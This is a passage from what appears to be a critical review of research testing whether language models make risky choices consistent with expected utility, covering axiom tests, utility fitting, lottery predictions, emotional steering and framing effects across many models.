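where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation. This is the expected utility of an agent that values a return x at x − βx², and a positive β means that it avoids risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Given a 10% return with a deviation of 20% or a 14% return with a deviation of 30%, the formula has Ministral 3 take the safer portfolio and Qwen 3 the riskier one (the two are equally good at a β of about 0.0067). But the estimates can depend heavily on wording. When the researchers replaced the sentences with a compact table, β for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002.

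To check the method, the researchers retrained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one to have a β of 0.0001 and the other 0.0045. On new portfolios, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456, so the method can find a utility function of this form when a model has one. It can't show that a model weighs outcomes by their probabilities, because the prompts don't present outcomes with probabilities, and an agent could make the same choices by trading one number against the other.

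### Continuity and independence

Tak and colleagues wrote questions for all four axioms, including the two that involve probabilities. The models they tested included Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, and the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of Olmo-3-7B. Qwen3 can answer with reasoning on or off, which allows a comparison within the same model. The models could answer A, B or "Indifferent". For each example, the last column of the table gives a rule that a model could follow to pass without weighing the probabilities.

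| Axiom | Example | Passing answer | Rule that also passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | The same option both times | Take the larger sum |
| Transitivity | Which is morally better: a lie that saves a life, the truth at the cost of a life, or silence at the cost of a life, compared two at a time | No cycle | Any fixed ranking |
| Continuity | $20 for sure, or a chance p of $30 and otherwise $10, with p raised from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points | A single switch | Refuse the gamble until p is 100% |
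| Independence | $30 or $20, each with a 67% chance and otherwise $10 | The same choice as between $30 and $20 for sure | Take the larger prize |

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't, across families and sizes. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and restricted their later analysis of preferences to reasoning models. The researchers generated answers at temperature 0, so random sampling didn't cause the failures, although slightly different wording might still have changed an answer.

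Passing is much less informative than failing here. In the continuity example, the gamble is worth 10 + 20p dollars on average, so an agent that maximizes expected money should switch at 50%. But the scoring accepts a single switch at any probability. The agent described earlier that refuses every gamble short of certainty violates continuity, yet it would switch once, between 95% and 100%, and receive a full score.

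The independence example is even easier to pass. Both options have the same 33% chance of $10, so the $30 option is at least as good whatever happens. An agent that treated 67% as 40% would still choose it. The common-ratio change is a harder test because an agent that distorts probabilities may reverse its choice.

The prompts for both axioms also told the model to maximize its monetary gain. Tak and colleagues included this instruction because they needed to know in advance how the model ranked the sums used in the mixtures. But the instruction supplies the utility function, so the test partly measures whether a model can follow an instruction and do the arithmetic. Their later money gambles omitted the instruction, and the reasoning models still mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. Without reasoning, models often gambled at nearly the same rate whether the gamble was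 worth more or less than the sure sum. The difference was at most 15%, though, so the models might still respond to a larger one.

Puutio and Do ran a test closer to the Allais paradox. They collected 1,600 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek and a model they call GPT-Mini. The models violated independence in 36% of cases on average. The rates were similar for inconsistent choices over time (34%), for different answers to gain and loss versions of a question (33%), and for cooperation in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma (32%), where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Puutio and Do consider these rates close to those of people in laboratory experiments and attribute them to training on next-token prediction.

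A violation rate of 36% doesn't by itself show that the models departed from expected utility. The noisy agent in the previous section, which follows expected utility except for random slips, gave contradictory answers in about 41% of paired choices. An agent that picked at random would do so in half of them. The share of choices going to each option in each pair would be better evidence than an average violation rate. The results also don't establish the explanation in terms of next-token prediction, because all four models were trained that way, which leaves no comparison. Cooperating in the last round needn't be a mistake if the model's utility includes the other player's payoff.

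### When the odds are unknown

Tak and colleagues also offered models a choice between two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Drawing a red ball from the chosen urn would win a sum such as $30. Most models chose the urn with the known mixture nearly every time, a much stronger tendency than people usually show. Olmo-3-7B Instruct mostly chose based on the order in which the urns appeared, which made it seem to have no preference between them.

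Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. It matters for outcome mediation because the agent may be responding to its lack of knowledge rather than to an estimate of the urn's payoff. If the models assign a red ball a 50% chance in either urn, the two options have the same expected utility, so expected utility can't explain a near-total preference for one of them.

The strong preference for the known urn doesn't prove this, however. With red as the only winning color, the preference could reflect either an aversion to unknown odds or a belief that the unknown urn holds fewer red balls than black. A model that believes the unknown urn holds only 20 red balls, for example, would give it a 40% chance of winning and should avoid it. The classic experiment, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, tests for such a belief by adding a second question in which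 black wins. A model that expects fewer red balls must expect more black ones, so it should now choose the unknown urn. If it strictly prefers the known urn both times, no belief about the unknown urn can explain its choices, because red and black would each need less than a 50% chance and the two chances must add up to 100%.

### Emotional states at fixed odds

Under outcome mediation, a choice shouldn't change unless the odds or the value of the outcomes change. Tak and colleagues tried to change a model's mood without changing the gambles. In one method, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a person who felt anger, joy, sadness or fear. In the other, they left the prompt unchanged and added a vector associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations.

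Both methods lowered the score on the axioms only slightly, with larger drops at higher intensities. An emotional model might therefore still act as if it had a consistent but different utility function. The money gambles are a better test of whether emotion changes how a model uses the odds. They offered a choice between a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning and a sure sum of $10 to $100. Prompted anger made Qwen3-4B gamble more often, even when the sure sum was worth more than the gamble.

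The same model's near-total refusal to gamble under prompted fear, described earlier, resembles a rule against gambles, but ordinary risk aversion could also produce it. The best gamble in the experiment had an expected value only about 15% above the sure sum. An agent whose utility is money raised to the power 0.7 would turn down every gamble. For example, the best gamble with a 70% chance of winning pays 1.64 times the sure sum, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 1.64^0.7, or about 0.99 times that of the sure sum. The coin flips are harder to explain this way. Under prompted fear, the model rejected all of them, including an even chance of winning $14 or losing $5. An expected utility agent would need to weigh losses at least 2.8 times as heavily as gains to reject that bet.

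One printed answer is even harder to reconcile with expected utility. Qwen3-4B was asked which of two actions was morally better. Option A would save one life for certain, while option B had a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. When prompted to show fear, the model calculated that B would save 3.5 lives on average but answered A, on the grounds that a fearful person would want certainty. When prompted to show anger, it answered B. Risk aversion can't explain the choice of A, because even the worst result of B saves more lives than A. Any utility function that depends only on the number of lives saved, and increases with it, ranks B above A.

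This is only one answer, and its reasoning text is muddled. It mentions a fear of saving nobody, which couldn't happen under either option. The reasoning text may also not show what determined the answer. When Qwen3-8B was given a choice between $20 and $30 with no emotional prompt, it generated reasoning that it couldn't really receive money and should respond "Indifferent", but then answered with the $30. The fear prompt also changes the task, because a model told to act frightened can comply by choosing whatever looks timid.

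Adding the emotion to the activations avoids that last problem, and its effects were milder. Under the fear vector, Qwen3-4B gambled less often, but it still gambled more as the gamble became more valuable. This pattern could come from a change in how the model evaluates the money or from a fixed reluctance to gamble, whatever the prizes. Tak and colleagues first fitted these choices with curves that have a slope, which measures how strongly the difference in expected value affects the choice, and a constant, which shifts the choice toward one option at every difference. A more negative constant under fear could reflect either explanation, and the two are hard to separate using gambles whose values all lie within 15% of the sure sum.

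## Predicting lottery choices from utilities over sure outcomes

A model could pass most of the axiom tests above without taking the probabilities into account. A more demanding test first measures how much a model values each outcome when it is certain, then uses those values to predict how the model ranks lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues ran this kind of test on 23 models, 18 open-weight and five proprietary (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2). All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

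### From repeated choices to utilities

The outcomes were 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers tested only 8,965 of them, about 7%. They started with random pairs, fitted rough utilities, and then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had close fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far. They showed the model each pair 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of 1.

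They fitted the utilities with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. This is a random utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). For each query, the agent draws a utility for both options from normal distributions and picks the option with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

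where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Two options with the same average utility each get half the choices, and the share of the better option rises toward 100% as the averages move apart.

The fit has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues tested it by using the fitted means to predict the model's majority choice on random pairs left out of the fit. The predictions were correct 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for a simulated agent that answered by flipping a coin. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU (correlation 0.76), a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects that the researchers used to measure general capability. The utilities predicted answers less accurately on open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. On these, the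 largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for preference cycles among random sets of three outcomes. They report that cycles became much less likely as models became more capable, with a probability below 1% for the largest models. An agent that flipped a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain. The later conference version of the paper gives the logarithm of GPT-4o's cycle probability as −1.61 without naming the base. The probability is therefore 2.5% if the base is 10, or 20% if the logarithm is natural. The paper gives −0.484 for the coin-flipping agent, which doesn't correspond to 25% in either base. Low rates are also easier to get when the outcomes range from coffee mugs to asteroid strikes, since few sets of three contain a close choice.

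### A scale that comes from noise

Expected utility depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, not just on their order. In the worked example at the start, these distances came from the odds at which the agent switched to a gamble, whereas a Thurstonian fit estimates them from how often the agent's choices contradict each other.

Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a mug 69% of the time, a horse over the kayak 84% of the time, and the horse over the mug 93% of the time. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the denominator in the formula is 1, and these percentages correspond to utility gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. With the mug at 0, the kayak is at 0.5 and the horse at 1.5, so the kayak lies a third of the way from the mug to the horse. Expected utility then predicts that the model will be indifferent between the kayak and a lottery that gives the horse with probability 1/3 and the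 mug otherwise, even though the model has never faced that choice.

The method does not guarantee this result. An agent with the same ranking could be indifferent at a probability of 2/3, because its willingness to take risks need not match how often it slips in choices without risk. If the lottery choices fit the prediction, two separate ways of measuring the distances agree, which would be a substantive finding about the model.

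Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the noise model may be wrong. Suppose an agent always takes $11 over $10, and always takes a pen with a spare refill over the same pen without one, but picks at random between either sum and either pen. An agent that maximizes expected utility could behave like this if all four options are worth nearly the same to it and it makes fewer mistakes when the options differ in only one respect. No Thurstonian model can reproduce these choices, even if each outcome has its own variance. Such a model predicts a 50% split only when two options have equal means, so all four means would have to be equal, and the model would then predict that the agent takes $11 over $10 only half the time.

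Large utility gaps are also difficult to measure directly. An option with a true choice share of 99% wins all 20 queries about 82% of the time, and one with a true share of 99.99% almost always does. The results are therefore often identical, although the second share implies a utility gap 1.6 times as large. The fit has to infer large gaps from chains of closer comparisons, which is one reason to concentrate queries on close pairs.

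Mazeika and colleagues ran a reassuring check on whether temperature, which changes the amount of noise, might also change the utilities. The fitted means of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. A correlation can't detect a change in the overall scale, but such a change wouldn't affect lottery predictions, which depend only on the relative distances between utilities.

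### Lotteries with stated odds

Mazeika and colleagues offered lotteries as options and estimated a utility U(L) for each lottery L from each model's choices. They compared this with the lottery's expected utility, Σ p(o)U(o), and averaged the absolute differences. This average error was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between error and MMLU score. They concluded that larger models come closer to maximizing expected utility.

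The correlation shows that the error fell, but not that it became small. The paper's chart of the errors runs from 0.3 to 1.0, so even the most capable models seem to have missed by roughly 0.3 on average. The utilities range from about −3 to 3. Whether 0.3 is a small error depends on how large the error would be for an agent that ignored the probabilities.

A lottery with a 70% chance of an outcome worth +1 and a 30% chance of one worth −1 has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An agent that ignores probabilities and values every lottery at the unweighted average of its outcomes would value this one at 0, an error of 0.4. The same agent would make no error on a 50/50 lottery. In general, its error on a two-outcome lottery is the distance between either outcome's probability and 50%, multiplied by the difference between the two utilities.

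Mazeika and colleagues compare the utility fit with a coin-flipping agent, but they give no such baseline for the lotteries. One is needed because, by a rough calculation, even an agent that ignores the odds would have an average error of only 0.28 on a scale where nearly all utilities lie between −3 and 3. This assumes that the utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that each lottery has two random outcomes, and that the odds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The two outcomes then differ by 1.13 on average, and the odds lie an average of 25 percentage points from 50%, which gives an average error of 1.13 × 0.25 = 0.28.

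The best models' error is about the same as this baseline's, so an average error near 0.3 isn't evidence that they used the odds. They may still have used them, because the real lotteries may have had outcomes that were further apart or odds that were more extreme, and either would raise the baseline's error.

Part of the trend may also have a simpler cause. If a weak model's fitted utilities were pure noise with the same spread, U(L) would be unrelated to the utilities of the outcomes, and the average error on 50/50 lotteries would be about 0.98, close to the top of the chart. The error could therefore fall from 1.0 to 0.3 just because more capable models give steadier answers, which makes their utilities easier to estimate.

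The paper's code and data are public, so other researchers could calculate the missing baseline from the same utilities and lotteries. A more direct test would keep two outcomes fixed, vary the probability of one from 10% to 90%, and plot U(L) against that probability. Under expected utility, the points would fall on a straight line from the utility of one outcome to that of the other. The plot would be flat if the model ignored the probabilities and curved if it distorted them.

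### Lotteries without stated odds

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the comparison with implicit lotteries, which don't state probabilities. They report that the utility of a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election, for example, roughly matches the average of the candidates' utilities, weighted by each candidate's chances. The error again fell as capability rose, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.68. They take this as a sign that models do more than insert stated percentages into a formula.

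When the prompt gives no percentages, the model can't calculate expected utility from stated numbers. But calculating it still requires each candidate's probability of winning, and the paper doesn't explain where these probabilities came from. If they weren't the model's own, a prediction error could mean that the model assigned the candidates different probabilities rather than that it failed to maximize expected utility.

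The opposite problem is that the probabilities may hardly affect the expected utility. Suppose a model gives three possible Democratic winners utilities of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The expected utility then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, whatever each candidate's chances. A model that rated anything connected with the Democratic Party at about 1 would come close to it. Testing whether beliefs about the election affect the evaluation requires candidates whom the model values very differently and evidence that changes their chances.

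### Steps toward a better outcome

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states because of what they are likely to lead to. They wrote 20 small Markov processes, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, each with two starting states and two final states. In one process, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%.

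The researchers fitted rewards for the two final states to each model's utilities for all four states. If promotion is worth +1 and burnout −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and not working should be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The mismatch between a model's utilities and the best-fitting values tended to be smaller in more capable models (a correlation of −0.56).

As a control, they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that, for example, working hard made promotion less likely. The mismatch no longer fell as capability increased (correlation 0.13). They describe the mismatch as much higher than before and take this as further evidence that models value certain outcomes as means to an end.

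This interpretation depends on whether the models saw the probabilities, and neither the main text nor the appendix includes this information. The prompts may have described only the four states, with the probabilities used only in the fit. The model's utility for "Bob works hard" would then be the same in both conditions. If that utility was 0.4, it would equal the expected value under the realistic odds but be one unit too high under the swapped odds, where the expected value is −0.6. In this case, the control shows that the utilities fit realistic odds better than unrealistic ones. That is some evidence that the model's evaluations reflect what usually happens, although a simple preference for hard work could also rank the two starting states correctly.

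The prompts may instead have stated the probabilities. An agent that maximizes expected utility should then have accepted the unrealistic odds and valued hard work at −0.6. A large mismatch would mean that the model had kept its usual view of hard work and not used the odds in the prompt, so the same result would count against expected utility over stated odds. The control does not show under either reading that stated odds changed the models' evaluations in the way the theory requires.

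### Changing the outcomes instead of the odds

All these predictions assume that the fitted utilities describe something stable. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) questions this assumption. It draws on the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's argument that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. Mazeika and colleagues had tested their fit on new pairs of the same outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues changed the outcomes, because a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

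The experiment started with statements from the earlier study that could be made better or worse in a single respect. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each statement, forming a seven-tier ladder with the original in the middle. GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders, and the experiment used the 100 that passed every check. Each model chose between each tier and each of 30 fixed comparison statements, with ten queries for each order of the two options, at temperature 0. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder statement over one comparison statement as the tier went from worst to best.

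A curve passes the main test, called strict monotonicity, if the share never falls from one tier to the next. The researchers also tested each curve for a statistically significant upward trend, which a curve can have despite a dip. Across 16 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two, an average of 77.2% of curves had such a trend, but only 59.5% never fell.

Unclear differences between the tiers can't easily explain this gap, because the models chose the better tier 97.3% of the time when they compared two tiers of the same ladder directly. The choices were also systematic. A formula fitted to 80% of the tier-and-statement pairs predicted the rest well, and much better than it did after the researchers shuffled the tier labels. The models responded to improvements in general, but not reliably at each step.

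Six models ran both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Upward trend, without reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
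| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell in five of the six models, by up to 33 percentage points in GPT-5.4-Nano, and lowered it in GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest, since GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, the one model in both studies, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are and that coherence doesn't simply emerge with capability.

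However, a 40% failure rate is compatible with a low rate of preference cycles. Strict monotonicity is a demanding measure because each curve has six steps and a single dip is enough to fail. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would correspond to a dip at about 8% of steps. A curve can also dip without a preference cycle. Suppose a model chooses tier 4 over a comparison statement 95% of the time and tier 5 over the same statement 90% of the time. The curve fails, but the model prefers both tiers to the statement. The majority preferences form a cycle only if the share drops from above one half to below it while the model still prefers tier 5 to tier 4.

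The measure can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that chose the ladder statement at every tier would get a perfect score without responding to the improvements. A flat curve can be reasonable, since even a poor version of a major benefit may be better than a trivial benefit, but it is weak evidence of coherent values. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate with reasoning and also the lowest rate of upward trends. At least 22% of its curves in that condition never fell but had no significant trend.

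This makes the benefit of reasoning harder to interpret. Reasoning made significant upward trends less common in all six models, including the five with higher pass rates. It may have made the models more consistent, or it may have made them choose the same side at every tier more often, which flattens the curves. The GPT-5.4 results give some support to the first explanation, because reasoning also made those models' choices on held-out pairs easier to predict. One could separate the two explanations by counting passes only among curves where the model's preference changes sides somewhere on the ladder.

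The ladders have weaknesses. One check tested whether each step changed only the intended property. Just 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed at all six steps, while 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers didn't exclude ladders for being inconclusive. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders on which it later scored well. The high accuracy in direct comparisons largely addresses these weaknesses, because it shows that each model mostly agreed with the order of the tiers. The weaknesses matter more for comparisons between subjects. With reasoning, the average pass rate was 89% for ladders about life and species but 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training data contain more disagreement about the last two subjects, but these averages are based on four ladders, three ladders and one ladder respectively.

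The experiment varies the quality of an outcome but never its probability, so it can't show whether a model weighs outcomes by their odds. But if a small improvement to an outcome can lower its choice share, a utility measured with one description may not apply to a slightly different description inside a lottery. A lottery prediction could then fail because the utility is unstable, even if the model used the odds correctly.

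The same design would work with odds. The seven tiers could be chances of 10%, 20% and so on up to 70% of winning the same prize, each compared with the same 30 statements. Each tier would stochastically dominate the one before, so no judge would have to decide which is better. If the choice share fell from one tier to the next by more than noise could explain, the choices would conflict with any utility function that ranks the prize above not winning it. If the share stayed flat where the fitted utilities predicted a change of preference, the model would be failing to use the odds. An average error over many different lotteries can hide this failure.

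## Same odds, different presentation

A test doesn't need fitted utilities if it keeps the outcomes and odds fixed and changes only how the prompt presents them. For example, "an 80% chance of $4,000" and "a 20% chance of nothing, otherwise $4,000" have the same expected utility, whatever the agent's utility for money.

Changing the presentation while keeping the odds and outcomes the same is the most direct test of outcome mediation. If the choice changes by more than noise can explain, something other than the expected outcomes may be affecting it, or the model may have read the odds or outcomes differently. For example, a model that misreads "a 20% chance of nothing" as a 40% chance will undervalue the lottery and may sensibly turn it down. Its belief is then wrong, but its choice still follows from the outcomes it expects. An unchanged choice is weaker evidence, because a model that ignores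 the odds altogether can also pass.

### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and 360 people in the United States on the same choices. Seven of the models were Claude Haiku 4.5, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1), two from DeepSeek (R1 and Chat) and two from Google (the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5). The other 13 came from the open Qwen and Olmo families, including six versions of Olmo 3 saved partway through training. The experiment used three pairs of options:

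| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for sure | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

The researchers swapped the order of the options, replaced gains with losses, and showed either the odds or a list of past payoffs. They also asked for answers with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. This made 324 questions per model, each asked ten times. They compared the answers with those of an agent that always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff.

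Among the seven models named above, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff-maximizing agent, while the other four had correlations below 0.5. Ge and colleagues call the first group reasoning models and the second conversational models. Models in the same group had correlations above 0.8 with each other, while correlations between models in different groups were typically about 0.6 or lower. Neither group chose much like people did, and the closest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's choices. People's choices barely correlated with the payoff-maximizing agent's (0.14), probably because the researchers had picked pairs on which people tend to choose differently from that agent.

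A high correlation with this agent doesn't show that a model is risk-neutral, because an agent whose utility is money raised to any power between 0.74 and 1.23 would make the same three choices among gains. The pairs can show whether a model combines payoffs and odds in roughly the right way, but not which utility function it uses.

Option order gives the clearest evidence against outcome mediation here, since swapping two options changes neither of them. The study's order score is 1 minus the average change in choice share after a swap, so a model that always answers "A" scores 0. Order had almost no effect on the reasoning models, but the conversational models often changed their choices. People scored closer to the reasoning models, but the study pooled their answers, so switches in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

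Asking for an explanation also changed choices. When asked for a one-sentence explanation, most models moved closer to the payoff-maximizing agent, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them partway back. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from that agent with either request. More than half of the reasoning models were stable, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed noticeably when asked for mathematics. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a conversational model that followed this order chose before it wrote the explanation. In that case, the request must have changed the choice, rather than the written explanation.

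### What mathematical training explains

Among the open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version trained for mathematics, behaved like a reasoning model. The instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B differed in the same way. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key cause of this difference.

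Olmo's training history complicates this conclusion. Its developers first fine-tuned the 7B reasoning version on example answers, then built the conversational version from the resulting model. After this first stage, the reasoning version's choices between stated odds already followed a simple formula of payoffs and probabilities almost perfectly (correlation 1.00). The conversational version followed such a formula less closely (0.80 after its own first stage and 0.73 at the end). Reasoning training was therefore not enough to keep the behavior after further training to answer conversationally.

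Writing out the steps before answering may explain the difference. Tak and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, described earlier, is some evidence for this because both conditions used the same weights. Ge and colleagues compared separately trained versions, which differ both in what they learned and in how much they write before choosing. Running their 324 questions on one model with reasoning on and off would help separate the two explanations.

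### Odds shown as past payoffs

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) explains that people who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. Prospect theory predicts that people give them too much weight when making a one-off choice from a written description. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

Ge and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which the model read a history of payoffs instead of building one through its own choices. They drew 20 or 100 payoffs at random from each lottery and listed them in the prompt. In the paper's example, a lottery with a 70% chance of $100 appears as 15 payoffs of $100 and 5 of $0.

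The seven models named above all moved away from the payoff-maximizing agent when they saw histories instead of stated odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Nearly all the open models also changed sharply, including those trained to reason. The larger ones, with 30 or 32 billion parameters, changed more than those with 7 billion, but their choices stayed closer to the payoff-maximizing agent's. The paper's summary that reasoning models behave similarly with either format therefore applies mainly to the leading commercial models and DeepSeek R1. People, by contrast, came closer to maximizing their expected payoff when they saw histories.

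A change of this kind can be reasonable, because a finite history contains different information from the stated odds. If an option with a 70% chance of winning wins 15 of 20 draws, the history shows a 75% win rate. An agent that saw only those draws, and initially considered every win rate equally likely, would put the chance of another win at 16/22, or about 73%, and would still be unsure of the true rate. The problem is bigger for small chances. A prize with a 10% chance never appears in about 12% of 20-draw histories, and an agent that saw only such a history could reasonably value that option very little.

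Chance can also easily reverse the order of close pairs. In the first pair, the expected payoffs differ by only 36 cents. If the two histories are drawn independently, the option with the lower expected payoff has the higher observed average nearly half the time, even with 100 draws. A model that calculates the averages correctly should then choose that option. Its choices need to be scored against the payoffs in the histories, because scoring them against the original odds would count good use of the evidence as a mistake.

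Conversational models might also misjudge the averages, especially when they answer with a single letter and can't write out a count. Many models chose more like the payoff-maximizing agent with 100 draws than with 20, so prompt length is unlikely to be the main difficulty. A better control would compare the full list with a sentence giving its totals, such as "paid $100 in 15 of 20 trials". If the draws are independent, both versions contain the same evidence about the odds, so uncertainty about them couldn't explain a different choice.

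### Saved or lost

Ge and colleagues also report that the conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, while the reasoning models weren't. But their loss questions change the outcomes as well as the wording. They score agents on whether their preference reverses when gains become losses, as a payoff-maximizing agent's does. A cautious agent might prefer a sure gain of $3,500 to an 80% chance of winning $5,000, and also accept a sure loss of $3,500 to avoid an 80% chance of losing $5,000. It would score 0 on this pair without violating expected utility.

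Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, kept the outcomes fixed but described them as either gains or losses. In one scenario, 600 people are at risk. In the gain version, one program saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss version, 400 people will die for certain under the first program. Three more scenarios, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, also used both wordings. The models answered without reasoning first, 120 times per wording in total. The last column of the table gives the gap between the two wordings after the models had read up to four cards with more information about the options.

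| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

These gaps are far too large to be noise, but they don't necessarily violate expected utility. A one-in-three chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average, the same as the safe program. An agent that values every life equally is therefore indifferent, and can let the wording break the tie without violating expected utility. (Two of the scenarios give the chance as a range from 10% to 50%, so the better option there depends on what probability the agent assumes.) The experimenter could test this explanation by raising the gamble's chance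 of success to 40% or 50%. If the model still chose differently under the two wordings, a tie couldn't be the reason. Finding the chance of success at which the model switches programs under each wording would also measure the framing effect, as the difference between the two in percentage points.

The model may also understand the outcomes differently in the two versions. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, cites findings by the psychologist David Mandel that the classic version of this effect in people largely disappears once researchers account for how people interpret the numbers. "200 people are saved" can mean that at least 200 survive, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 die. On this reading, the safe program is better in the gain version than in the loss version, so an agent could change its choice just because it expects different outcomes.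 Prompts that state the fate of all 600 people under both programs would remove the ambiguity.

The cards are weak evidence that more information makes models less sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that most of the cards counted against the gamble. Most models chose the safe option almost every time under gain wording, so these cards could only raise the share of safe choices under loss wording. That would shrink the gap even if the models were just as sensitive to wording as before. GPT-4o-mini's gap was slightly larger with four cards than with none. Among decisions by 198 students who opened at most one card, the gap was 19 points, but the students saw different topics under each wording and always saw the gain scenarios first.

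### Advice about the same probability

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, varied the odds to avoid depending on ties. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal matters, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good result. The gain version stated the chance of the good result, and the loss version stated the chance of not getting it. Seven models recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.63% were direct switches between "yes" and "no". In the most common change, a model was uncertain under the gain wording and advised against the action under the loss wording.

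Models that reason before answering were also affected by the wording. The recommendation changed in 33.4% of cases for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than for GPT-4.1-mini (29.2%), Gemini 3 Flash (23.4%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (22.8%) or Qwen3-VL-235B (21.6%). GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive, at 63.3%. In the three models tested for this, the recommendation changed much more often between the two wordings than between repeated answers to the same wording.

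Loss wording may change the models' advice by raising their estimates of risk. All seven models rated the action as riskier on average under loss wording, by 0.285 points on a five-point scale. The difference was largest, at 0.535 points, when the good result had a 20% chance, and was 0.109 points when it had an 80% chance. If a model advises "no" only above some level of perceived risk, this difference could change its advice even if the wording had no other effect. However, the models gave the risk rating and the recommendation in the same answer, so the rating could be a justification for the advice rather than its cause.

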